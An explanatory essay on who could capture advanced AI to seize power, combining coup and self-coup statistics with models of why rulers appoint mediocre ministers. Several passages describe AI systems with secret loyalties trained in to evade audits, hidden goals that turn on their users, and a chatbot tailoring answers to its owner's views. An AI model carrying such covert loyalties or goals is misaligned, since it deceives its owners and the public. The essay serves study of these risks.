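# Who is most likely to capture AI for concentrated power: incompetent leaders, insiders or non-state groups

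## What would capturing AI mean, and who could do it?

Capturing AI means that one person or a small group gains control of advanced artificial intelligence and uses it to escape checks on their power. These include legal checks, such as courts, elections and company boards, and practical ones, such as an army's ability to refuse orders and a staff's ability to walk out. The researchers who worry about this are mostly concerned with systems much more capable than the chatbots of the mid-2020s. Such systems would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning and persuading, and could run in millions of copies. Whoever controlled them could do alone what rulers and companies have so far needed thousands of people to do.

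Capture differs from an AI takeover, in which the systems seize power for themselves, because captured AI may do exactly what its operators want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about concentrated power in general, noting that AI can shift power among people and institutions without acting independently. Success at alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people give them, would therefore not remove the danger, and might give a captor a more dependable tool. A capture could still end in a takeover. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that a plotter might unknowingly rely on AI with hidden goals, win, and then lose everything to it.

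Market dominance alone is not capture. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia's products made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Regulators can still fine these firms, and courts can still break them up. Stead and Hobbs call AI-driven concentration extreme only when an actor also uses its power to disempower a majority of people, and when the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. But dominance can turn into capture. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company grows rich enough to build its own factories and robots. It goes beyond monopoly when the government tries to break it up and the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones.

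Capture also requires less concentration of power than the worst outcomes in this literature. A president who used AI to dissolve the legislature would have captured it, even if neighbouring countries stayed free. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses that term only for a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. The profile notes that this is far from today's world, where no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Seizing one government could bring that outcome much closer without reaching it.

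### Why rulers need other people

No ruler can police a city alone, however feared he is. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so those who govern must rely on opinion, meaning people's belief that the government serves their interest or has a right to rule. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume thought a tyrant could not rule by fear alone, because his bodily strength reaches only a short distance and the rest of his power comes from people who obey because they think they should, or because they suppose that everyone else thinks so.

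Modern states depend on a much wider circle of people. Soldiers supply the force, officials carry out the decisions, and workers produce the wealth that funds both. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence without a sudden seizure of power, argues that because police and soldiers come from the population, a government that does the population too much harm risks that they will overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. The wider population could also revolt. Healthy, contented citizens work more and pay more tax, as 80,000 Hours observes, which gives even a selfish government some reason to look after them. Similarly, a chief executive needs a board and senior managers who will go along.

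AI that did these jobs would not need persuading. A robot soldier would fire on the crowd if instructed to, and an automated tax office would open the file on the opposition leader without telling a journalist. Stead and Hobbs distinguish two losses here. "Unitary leadership" means that a leader no longer needs the generals and senior officials who could once have removed him. "Human redundancy" is the same loss for everyone else, whose labour and service no longer give them a stake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also makes this argument, and Magee quotes him saying that today's autocracies are limited by their need for humans to carry out orders. The Decoder reports that his main concern about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button".

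The full argument assumes machines that can do physical work as well as office work, because the people who load, repair and refuel drones can refuse to continue. But a plotter would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the other units stayed in barracks. People's ability to refuse would therefore become a weaker check well before automation removed it entirely. Automation does not have to weaken the check at all, since engineers could train military systems to refuse illegal orders, and Forethought expects them to face considerable pressure to do so. Much depends on whom the systems obey and who gets to decide that.

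### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three features of advanced AI that would make a seizure of power easier.

An AI system has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one person or small group over the law and institutions. Suppose a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots follow his orders. The engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. This can happen even if no one intends to seize power at the start, because the head of state has real authority over the army, the demand sounds reasonable, and it is hard to write down what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis when the authorities disagree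 about what is legal.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves someone other than its apparent owner. In Forethought's example, a chief executive who has replaced his company's researchers with obedient AI tells it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on, and eventually the army buys a product that contains it. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already train simple versions into open-weight models, which anyone may download and alter, and that these versions escape audits in which the examiner sees only the model's answers. Doing this to a leading company's main product is much harder. In 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it would be very difficult to do unnoticed, because the training takes so much technical work. Here too, the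 safeguard is that many people might notice and object, and automating AI research would reduce their number.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government centralises AI development for security reasons and lets only the president and a few officials use the best hacking systems. When the legislature opposes him, the president uses them to hack the army's robots, disables some, and imposes martial law with the rest. The robots had a sound chain of command and no hidden allegiance. Exclusive access would also help with the other two routes, because the AI could advise a ruler on how to get loyal systems adopted or help a chief executive hide a system's loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

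These scenarios all depend on AI much more capable than what existed when Forethought published them in April 2025. They are arguments about what such AI would make possible, and they include no estimate of how often anyone would try.

### The candidates

A head of state already commands the army and the civil service, at least on paper, and would seek to remove the limits on that command. In a self-coup (also called an autocoup or autogolpe), a ruler already in office suddenly and illegally seizes extra power. In backsliding, an elected government gradually removes the checks on its own power, often lawfully.

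Military officers directly control troops and weapons. When they try to take power, it is usually through a coup, an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually officers, to remove the sitting ruler. Forethought also uses the word for seizures of power by presidents and company chiefs, which matters when comparing its claims with historical figures for coups in the narrower sense.

The leaders and staff of AI companies control the technology itself but have no army. They and military officers are both insiders, meaning people whose jobs already give them access to the state's force or to an AI company's systems. Some insiders have much more power than others. An engineer may be able to alter a model for a few hours, while a chief executive may be able to decide who reviews the change.

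Non-state groups are armed, criminal or political organisations outside both the government and the AI companies. They start without the government's force or the companies' AI systems. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares the actors who might tamper with AI models. It describes insiders as having high technical capability and direct access to the training systems. Terrorists, by its account, have moderate capability, tightly limited money and expertise, and one method of attack, which is planting corrupted material in public datasets. These are analysts' judgements about sabotage, which falls far short of using a model to rule a country. An outside group could try to take what it lacks by hacking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack on an automated army, unlike a bombing raid, can leave the attacker in control of the weapons.

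Forethought considers company leaders, heads of state and military officials the most likely to capture AI. These roles can overlap. If a government took over AI development and appointed one director, that person would be both a state official and the head of an AI project.

### Incompetence is a quality, and a post is a position

"Incompetent leaders" does not fit on this list because it names a quality that the holder of any position may have, while the other labels name positions. One person can be both an incompetent leader and an insider. The question therefore has two parts: which position gives the best chance of capturing AI, and whether competence raises or lowers that chance for the person who holds it.

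There are also two kinds of competence. Governing competence is skill at running a country or organisation well. Power competence is skill at gaining and keeping power, and a dreadful administrator may have plenty of it. Mobutu Sese Seko, for example, seized power in the Congo as army chief in 1965 and held it until 1997. He moved ministers and commanders around before any of them could build a following, and he bought off rivals or set them against one another. Meanwhile, roads decayed, prices ran out of control, and unpaid soldiers looted the capital in 1991 and again in 1993. Mobutu survived three decades of his own misrule, but when rebels with Rwandan and Ugandan backing marched across the country in 1996 and 1997, much of his army fled. It is hard to tell how much of the misrule was inability, because a ruler who fears his own generals may prefer a weak army.

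Rulers face what scholars of autocracy call the loyalty-competence trade-off, a choice between able subordinates who may betray them and mediocre ones who are safer. A ruler who keeps choosing the safe ones ends up with an incompetent government. Incompetence at the top may therefore result from how a ruler keeps power, and need not have helped him gain it.

### What there is to go on

By early October 2026 there was no publicly known case of a completed capture of AI. Past attempts to seize power show what positions the plotters held and how well they did. But all of those plotters needed human accomplices, and advanced AI might remove that need. The historical record is therefore a better guide to who has the motive and opportunity to seize power than to who would succeed with AI. Researchers can use formal models of autocracy to work out what a ruler would do if loyal and able servants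 became cheap, a situation with no historical record. The conclusions are only as reliable as the models' assumptions about what rulers want and know.

The early AI incidents are real but small. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to users of Musk's social network. The company said an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). One insider could therefore change how a widely used system responded, though the change was so crude that the public noticed at once. Two months later, the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's stance on an issue before answering (The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views*, 2025).

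By xAI's account, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the model was asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to match the company. This looks like loyalty to an owner, but Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret only if someone instilled it on purpose and did not disclose it. If xAI's account is right, nobody instilled it on purpose, and the model drifted towards its owner's views without an order from anyone.

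## Who has seized power in the past?

Dictators who lose power by force usually lose it to people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik looked at authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 by means that the constitution did not provide for. This excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Svolik could establish how 303 of these 316 leaders fell. Insiders removed 205 (68%), popular uprisings drove out 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

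Svolik uses "insiders" to mean people from the dictator's inner circle, the government or the security forces. He calls all 205 removals coups, so his figure includes Leonid Brezhnev replacing Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as well as army officers overthrowing Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. The figure is therefore better evidence about insiders in general than about soldiers. Archigos, a database of national leaders that includes democracies, gives a similar share. Zhu (2024) reports in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* that coups removed 246 of the 374 leaders in the database who left office irregularly, or 66%.

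These figures cover only the plotters who succeeded. McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, notes that about two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data lost power unconstitutionally, which means that insiders brought down somewhat under half of all dictators. The chance that any particular general or minister will bring down a dictator is far lower, since most never try.

Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can stop him from taking more power at their expense only by threatening to remove him. This threat is unreliable because the allies cannot be sure that a rebellion would work, and a failed one could kill them. A ruler can therefore make a small grab for power, see whether anyone moves against him, and make another. After several successes, he may be too strong for his allies to remove. Saddam Hussein, Muammar Qaddafi and Joseph Stalin all became that strong. A foreign army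 overthrew Hussein, an uprising overthrew Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Few dictators get that far. McGovern reports that their median time in power is three and a half years, and that only about one in ten lasts twenty years. A ruler with loyal AI might become that strong sooner, leaving his allies less time to stop him.

### How often coups succeed

Political scientists often rely on a list of coups that Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne published in 2011 and have updated since. They include only overt attempts at coups in the narrow sense, and count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes*, which uses their data, gives 491 attempts since 1950, or roughly one per country every 25 years. About half succeeded, though success rates vary widely between countries. Plotters succeeded in 9 of 13 attempts in Haiti and 11 of 23 in Bolivia,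 but failed in all 13 in Venezuela.

The Cline Center at the University of Illinois lists 1,161 events since the Second World War, more than twice as many as Powell and Thyne. It includes conspiracies that never became attempts, as well as 66 events that Powell and Thyne considered and discarded. In February 2026 it added 47 more events from Colpus, a dataset by John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright. The familiar claim that half of all coups succeed therefore covers only plots that became open attempts. Counting plots that the police broke up at the planning stage would lower the figure, and no dataset includes plots that nobody discovered.

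The same February release is the newest of these sources to cover 2025. Its editors added 20 events from their annual review. One is dated 26 November 2025, when army officers in Guinea-Bissau announced that they had deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló. The editors mislabelled it a conspiracy and corrected this a week later. The review also covers failed coups and plots, so the 20 additions should not be read as 20 coups in 2025. The Cline Center has published its yearly updates in January or February since 2023, so a comparable count for 2026 is unlikely before early 2027.

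### When the ruler is the plotter

Presidents who try to extend their own rule succeed more often than officers who try to overthrow them. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (September 2024), counts 83 attempted self-coups in 63 countries between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded. Zhu's working paper from June 2024 had counted 106 attempts and 86 successes (81%) between 1945 and 2020. The thesis covers three more years but has 23 fewer cases, which suggests how much the totals depend on which events are coded as self-coups.

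In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) used eight existing datasets and further research to verify 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Zhu's count of 83 covers nearly the same period, so the difference comes mainly from what each author counted. Zhu counts attempts by leaders to stay in office beyond the limit that applied when they took office, including slow and formally legal attempts that defeat the limit's purpose. Goldsmith counts sudden, illegal power grabs in which a sitting leader weakens the institutions that check him, whether or not he also lengthens his term.

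President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and suspended the constitution in 1992, which fits Goldsmith's definition exactly, but Zhu dates the self-coup to 1993, when a new constitution allowed Fujimori to run again. Zhu also includes Vladimir Putin's move to prime minister in 2008, with an ally as president, although it broke no obvious law and was not sudden. Zhu discarded 229 of the 279 cases in an older dataset of takeovers by sitting rulers because the ruler had gained power without trying to extend his time in office.

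Goldsmith's definition fits the capture of AI better. A president who used AI to disable the courts would escape a major check on his power that day, even if he later left office on schedule. But the 77% success rate is based on Zhu's definition, and sudden power grabs may not succeed as often as attempts to extend a term.

Zhu also breaks the attempts down by method:

| What the ruler tried | Attempts | Successes |
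|---|---|---|
| Allow his own re-election | 37 | 26 |
| Remove term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Become leader for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delay elections | 5 | 5 |
| Obtain a one-off extension | 5 | 4 |
| Change the length of a term | 5 | 4 |
| Move power to another office and take it | 4 | 2 |
| Refuse to accept an election result | 3 | 0 |
| Install a figurehead | 3 | 3 |
| Cancel elections | 3 | 3 |
| Rig elections | 1 | 0 |

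Some of the most brazen methods never failed. Zhu concludes that the outcome depends less on whether the move is legal than on whether the ruler already controls the courts, the legislature and the security forces. That seems right, but it makes the success rate harder to interpret, because a ruler who can declare himself president for life without serious resistance probably already had that control.

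The three rulers who refused to accept an election result all failed. Three cases are too few to prove much, but these rulers acted at a bad moment, just after a public defeat and with a rival waiting to take over. Zhu cites Donald Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 American election as an example. The Cline Center classifies the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a self-coup and a coup by dissidents, so a single attempt can involve both a ruler and people with no government post.

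The gap between the success rates of self-coups (77%) and coups (about 50%) probably overstates the ruler's advantage, because failed self-coups are easier to miss than successful ones, which leave evidence such as a new constitution or a missing election. A president who sounds out his party about a third term, meets resistance and drops the idea may leave no trace. A self-coup is also a smaller undertaking than a coup, since the ruler already has the job and wants to keep it.

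Still, the advantages Zhu lists are real. A sitting ruler has the state's money and staff. He can move gradually, which gives him time to win over the elite. He can also present each step as a constitutional amendment or a court ruling, so opponents find it hard to decide when to resist. These advantages would help a ruler who wanted control of AI. He could request it in the defence budget, on national security grounds, and acquire it over several years.

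### How long the winners last

According to Zhu's thesis, rulers who carried out a self-coup stayed in power for an average of 9.4 years beyond the end of their original term, while leaders installed by a coup lasted an average of 6.6 years. The gap was much wider in the earlier working paper, at 10.8 years against 5.4. The thesis figures exclude anyone who lasted less than 180 days, which raises the average for leaders installed by a coup, because many new leaders fall within weeks.

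Much of the gap disappears when Zhu estimates each leader's risk of removal over time, allowing for changes in the economy and in political violence. Compared with leaders who took office normally, self-coup leaders have 1.22 times the risk of removal and coup-installed leaders 1.26 times, but neither difference is statistically significant. The type of regime matters more. Compared with leaders of regimes dominated by one party, leaders of military regimes face about three times the risk, and leaders of personalist regimes, where power rests more with one man than with a party or an army, face 1.8 times the risk.

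This adjustment has a problem, though, because coups often produce military regimes. If coups shorten a leader's time in office by creating unstable military governments, comparing leaders within the same type of regime removes part of the effect that Zhu wanted to measure. Zhu also counts leaders who arrived by coup and later extended their terms as coup-installed. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who took power in Tunisia in 1987 and had his term limit removed in 2002, therefore adds 23 years to the record of coups. So Zhu did not find an independent effect, but one may still exist.

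The evidence on institutions is clearer. Zhu measures democracy with the Polity V index, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. A country's score falls sharply after a coup but typically recovers within two years, whereas after a self-coup it is still down two years later. This is probably because a coup breaks up the old government and leaves the new one with few allies, while a self-coup leaves the same people in charge with fewer restraints. Goldsmith finds that foreign economic aid tends to make competitive elections less likely after a self-coup, which differs from the pattern after ordinary coups. This matters a lot for lasting control of AI, because people trying to undo a self-coup still have to get past the ruler who carried it out.

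### Officers join the side they expect to win

About half of coup attempts fail, even though the plotters choose the time and usually have guns. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) attributes the outcome to what officers believe about one another. Most officers have no part in planning a coup and must decide within hours whether to support it, and they want to be on the winning side. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, points out that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

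Game theorists call a coup a coordination game, meaning that each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Suppose that two colonels command the only regiments near the capital. If both support the coup it succeeds, and if both stay loyal it fails, but they keep their posts either way. If they split, their regiments fight and one colonel may hang. Each will therefore do what he expects the other to do, so they may both defend a president they detest.

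The plotters need to convince the colonels that the coup has already succeeded. They should do this on national radio, because each colonel then hears the announcement, knows that the other has heard it, and knows that the other knows this about him. Secret phone calls would not be enough, since neither colonel would know that the other had been called. Game theorists call this kind of shared awareness common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh borrowed much of the idea from political scientist Michael Chwe. The War on the Rocks reviewer compares the technique to C. Northcote Parkinson's advice on handling a wavering politician, which was to surround him with your supporters until he believes that everybody will vote your way.

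Rank matters in this theory because it affects what a plotter can make others believe. A general can call the other commanders to a meeting and tell them that the army has decided. A major with one battalion has to seize the radio station and bluff. Sergeants can seize the station too, but listeners have less reason to believe that the army will follow them. Troops still matter, partly because they show that the plotters are serious, but a small force can win if the rest of the army believes it has won.

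High rank does not guarantee that a coup will succeed. The men who detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, publicly defied them from the top of a tank. Commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters formally controlled almost all the country's armed and security forces, but they failed to persuade the people in those forces that everyone else would obey.

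Singh devotes a chapter to the Soviet case, but his most detailed evidence comes from Ghana. The analyst Mitchell Sutton reports that Singh and his associates interviewed many participants and bystanders there, and that Singh also tests the theory statistically across countries in the book. An obvious weakness of such interviews is that an officer who changed sides has reasons to say afterwards that he wanted to avoid bloodshed, even if he didn't. The theory does explain why large armies sometimes surrender to small groups of men within a few hours, which is difficult to explain by firepower or popular anger.

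Capozza's *When Coups Win* also treats coups as a problem of coordination among the elite. In its model, how much a person contributes to a coup depends on their weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power. People without these add nothing, however many there are. This fits Svolik's figures, in which insiders removed more than six times as many dictators as popular uprisings did. It also suggests that an outside group would gain little from using AI to increase its numbers unless AI also gave it force or access.

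### Why the success rate stays near half

Capozza argues that the 50% success rate for coups mostly reflects when plotters decide to act, not how well governments defend themselves. Coups are "launched, not drawn," in the paper's phrase, meaning that they are not a random sample of all the coups that might have happened. Plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution.

Suppose a plotter gains G by winning, loses L by failing, and has a chance p of success. Acting is better than staying loyal when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means p must exceed L/(G + L). He will wait for a one in two chance if failure is as bad as winning is good, and for three in four if failure is three times as bad. When plotters act as soon as their chances pass this threshold, the success rate that historians observe will be close to the threshold.

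This would explain why, as Capozza notes, coup attempts have become much rarer while their success rate has barely changed. When rulers are better protected, fewer plotters see a chance worth taking, but those who do are about as likely to succeed as earlier plotters were. The success rate can therefore stay the same even if the danger of a coup falls a long way or rises.

Success rates are also a limited guide to how dangerous different groups are, because each group may wait for good odds before acting. Suppose that generals could mount a coup with even odds in any year, but sergeants only once in a generation. If both groups wait for even odds, both will succeed half the time, although generals are far more dangerous. Differences in how often groups attempt coups may therefore be more informative than differences in how often they succeed. Capozza finds the highest success rate among the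 plotters with the least firepower, which would be hard to explain if the rate measured strength.

If secretly loyal AI systems let a plotter prepare without confiding in anyone and abandon the plan unnoticed, he would lose less by failing. If L fell from equal to G to a third of G, he would act at a one in four chance of success instead of one in two. There would be more attempts and a smaller share would succeed, but the number of successful seizures could still rise. A run of clumsy failures would then be weak evidence that the danger was small.

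Self-coups fit the calculation less well. A president whose attempt fails can sometimes serve out his term, and Zhu has a separate category for rulers who did. Such mild consequences should encourage riskier attempts and lower the success rate, but 77% of self-coups succeed, well above the rate for coups. Many rulers may start from such a strong position that, when they first consider a self-coup, their chances are already far above the level that would justify an attempt. Failed self-coups may also often go unrecorded. Both explanations are probably true, but the available counts do not show how much each contributes.

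### How well the record carries over to AI

Most coups have happened in countries very unlike the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are mainly based. In Powell and Thyne's data for 1950 to 2010, Africa had 36.5% of all coup attempts, the Americas 31.9%, the Middle East 15.8%, Asia 13.1% and Europe 2.6%. Zhu notes that more than a third of coups since 1950 took place in ten countries, and many of the countries with the most attempts were poor and had weak institutions.

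Officers in rich, stable countries could still be a threat, even though they have rarely tried to seize power. They may be committed to constitutional government, or they may have held back only because too many colleagues would refuse to join. AI would not directly affect the commitment of the first group, but it could remove the obstacle for the second. Few of these officers ever had good odds of success, so the past gives little indication of how many belong to each group.

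The record of self-coups is a closer match. In Zhu's data up to 2018, parliamentary democracies had one attempt in 2,368 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Presidential democracies had 27 attempts in 1,642 country-years, or about 1.6% a year, and personalist regimes had 26 in 1,308, or about 2%. The rate for regimes with a dominant party was about 0.8%. After adjusting for the level of democracy, income and several other differences, Zhu finds that the odds of an attempt are nearly five times as high in a presidential democracy as under a dominant party. Zhu found no statistically significant link between income per head and self-coup attempts, so wealth may offer less protection against self-coups than it seems to offer against military coups.

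Two findings are somewhat reassuring. Strong democratic institutions reduce the risk, with each extra point on the Polity scale cutting the odds of an attempt by about 9%. And in a typical self-coup in this dataset, a president wants another term, which is a far more modest aim than permanent control over everyone else. However, self-coups have been more than twice as likely since the Cold War as during it, while ordinary coups have become rarer since the 1990s. Recent decades therefore give more reason to worry about rulers, and less to worry about officers, than the whole period does.

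The hardest problem with these rates is that they depend on human accomplices, whom advanced AI might replace. The two colonels decide the outcome because their soldiers will follow them and because each can wait to see what the other does. A drone that takes its orders from a plotter's software does not wait. If one person controlled a garrison made up entirely of machines, there would be no coordination game, and a success rate that reflects the doubts of human officers would be almost useless for estimating that person's chances. If several people controlled separate groups of machines, they would face the same coordination game as the colonels. A partly automated army would be somewhere in between.

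Whether insiders would keep their historical advantage depends on where it came from. If it came from access to the ruler, his guards and his weapons, it should carry over to whoever can alter the AI systems that replace those guards and weapons. If it came from years of friendship and shared service, which showed plotters whom they could trust, AI would make it less valuable, because a plotter would need to trust fewer people. That would also help an outsider who stole access. Svolik's data cannot separate these two explanations, because the insiders who removed those 205 dictators usually had both access and friends.

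There is no comparable record for the leaders of AI companies. Researchers built these datasets to study seizures of national governments, mostly by people who already held some part of the state, so the absence of AI executives among the winners is not evidence that one would fail. The closest historical comparison may be Brezhnev, who had allies in the party and the security service and did not need military force to replace Khrushchev. But he needed a majority of his colleagues to turn against Khrushchev, and they could have refused.

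## Why do rulers appoint incompetent people?

Anyone a ruler appoints to a senior post may later help to remove him. Khrushchev had promoted Brezhnev, who turned against him in 1964 along with several other colleagues who owed Khrushchev their careers. Faced with a trade-off between loyalty and competence, many rulers seem to choose loyalty and appoint mediocrities.

Some rulers appoint incompetent people as a side effect of trusting their own families. Scharpf and Gläßel (2019) point out in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* that Saddam Hussein put relatives in charge of his intelligence services whether or not they knew the work. In formal theories of the trade-off between loyalty and competence, a ruler may even reject an able minister because he is able.

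### What an able minister can see

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin made this argument in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), a game-theoretic model named after the chief ministers of Muslim monarchs. The danger in the model is that the vizier, who does not want the throne himself, will accept payment to betray the ruler to someone who does.

The ruler first chooses a vizier, whose competence is his skill at judging how much danger the ruler is in. A challenger then appears, and the ruler depends on the vizier to find out whether the challenger is strong enough to win. The vizier assesses the danger, learns what the challenger would pay for his help, and decides whether to warn the ruler or betray him. If the ruler survives, he rewards or punishes the vizier; otherwise, the vizier collects his bribe from the challenger.

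A mediocre vizier is loyal because he cannot tell a serious plot from a hopeless one. Joining the wrong one could get him killed, so he reports whatever he hears. An able vizier may have the same morals and ambitions, but he can tell which plots are serious, so he can wait to betray the ruler until he finds one that will succeed.

One of the two authors later described this as a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *why yes men are so incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work and is no use for precise forecasts. It does give an exact condition for betrayal, though. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, derive it from a slightly more general version of the same game. Let q be the chance that the ruler really is vulnerable. Let θ be the chance that the minister judges this correctly, which runs from 0.5 for a man who might as well toss a coin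 to 1 for a man who is always right. An honest minister earns a wage w. A minister who hides a threat receives R from the challenger if the ruler falls, and suffers a punishment π if the ruler survives. A minister who believes that the ruler is vulnerable will hide it only if

R > w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)

The fraction at the end is the minister's estimate, given what he has seen, of the probability that the ruler is safe. As θ rises, this probability falls, and so does the price of betrayal.

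To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the ruler is vulnerable 20% of the time, the wage is 10 and the punishment is 30. Challengers' offers average 20, with large offers rarer than small ones (an exponential distribution). The last three columns give the chance that the ruler falls in any one contest with a challenger.

| How often the minister judges correctly | Chance that his alarm is justified | Smallest bribe that would turn him | Ruler falls through his error | Ruler falls through his betrayal | Total |
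|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 117 | 8.0% | under 0.1% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 50% | 50 | 4.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 83% | 18 | 1.0% | 7.6% | 8.6% |

The weakest minister almost never betrays the ruler, but he misses so many real threats that he is nearly as dangerous as the most competent one. The minister of middling ability is the safest of the three, so even a terrified ruler in this example would not want a complete fool. The model therefore explains why rulers appoint mediocre people better than it explains why they appoint stupid ones.

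A ruler also has a reason to choose a cleverer minister than the safest candidate. A poor judge of threats raises many false alarms, and responding to them uses up resources. With these numbers, the weakest minister would see danger 44% of the time, more than twice as often as it exists. Egorov and Sonin find that rulers choose abler ministers when precautions take more resources, and less able ones when losing power would be worse for the ruler.

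A ruler can raise the price of betrayal in the formula by paying ministers more or threatening them with harsher punishment. But the threat works only on a minister who thinks the ruler might survive to carry it out. A minister who is always right about whether the ruler will lose betrays him only when certain that he will. The punishment term therefore falls to zero, and the minister will betray the ruler for anything above his wage.

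### Why weak rulers choose mediocrity

A simpler example, again with made-up figures, shows why the choice depends on how secure the ruler is. Suppose office is worth 100 to the ruler if he keeps it and 0 if he loses it. An able minister adds 20 to its value by running the country better, but raises the chance of overthrow from 5% to 30%. The ruler's expected value is 0.70 × 120 = 84 with the able minister and 0.95 × 100 = 95 with a mediocre one, so a ruler who cares only about himself appoints the mediocre one.

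A secure ruler might face a 10% chance of overthrow with the able minister and a 1% chance with the mediocre one. The able minister is then worth 0.90 × 120 = 108 and the mediocre one 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the ruler does better with the able one. The able minister is just as clever and contributes just as much in both cases, but treason is less likely to succeed against a secure ruler.

The insecure ruler rejects the able minister by a wide margin. He would accept him if the risk of overthrow were below about 21%, or if the minister added at least 36 instead of 20. An insecure ruler can therefore still appoint someone with exceptional talent, but may turn down someone with ordinary talent.

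The formula for betrayal helps explain why the same minister should be more dangerous to a weak ruler. If the ruler is vulnerable only 5% of the time instead of 20%, a minister who judges correctly 95% of the time has more reason to doubt himself when he thinks the ruler is vulnerable. The price of his betrayal rises from 18 to 50, so the more secure ruler gets more loyalty without paying more for it.

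Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It describes a model in progress, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which a minister who seizes power then has to worry about a minister of his own. The choice of deputy depends partly on the ruler's own ability. An incompetent ruler doubts that he would win a fight with a deputy, so he would have to share too much to keep one content and may prefer to have none. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular right-hand man and often served as his own defence minister. Most dictators pick a deputy of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. An able ruler can risk an able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, though Gehlbach thinks such partnerships are rare because the right person also has to be available.

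Gehlbach uses these cases to illustrate the model, and three hand-picked cases cannot test it. Atatürk's case does complicate the idea that incompetence is a symptom of concentrated power, because his power was highly concentrated and his deputy was excellent. In both models, a ruler appoints mediocre subordinates when he is afraid and is free to choose them himself. Concentrated power gives him that freedom, because no legislature or party can insist on a better candidate, but it does not necessarily make him afraid.

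### Repression makes the problem worse

The secure ruler chose the able minister on the assumption that he would lose only his office if he fell from power. Suppose instead that he would also be executed, and call the extra loss D. The able minister is now worth 108 − 0.10D to him and the mediocre one 99 − 0.01D. Once D passes 100, which means that he fears death as much as he values ruling, even the secure ruler picks the mediocre minister. An elected leader who can expect to leave office safely does not have this reason to avoid able colleagues.

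Rulers can cause this fear themselves. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin extend the vizier game to a series of power struggles in which each winner decides whether to execute the loser. Execution has an immediate benefit, because a rival who is spared will always challenge the ruler again unless one of them dies first, while a new challenger only sometimes appears after an execution.

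A ruler who kills a rival puts himself in more danger later. He has shown what he would do to the next rival, so anybody who overthrows him cannot safely let him live, because he might return to power, as deposed leaders often have. Egorov and Sonin report that 17 of Mexico's 54 leaders in the nineteenth century held the post more than once, and that Deng Xiaoping returned to power after his own disgrace. Because losing power could now get him killed, the ruler values survival more and appoints people who are more loyal but less able. They give him worse advice, which makes him more likely to make a disastrous mistake. Egorov and Sonin call this condition "degenerate autocracy".

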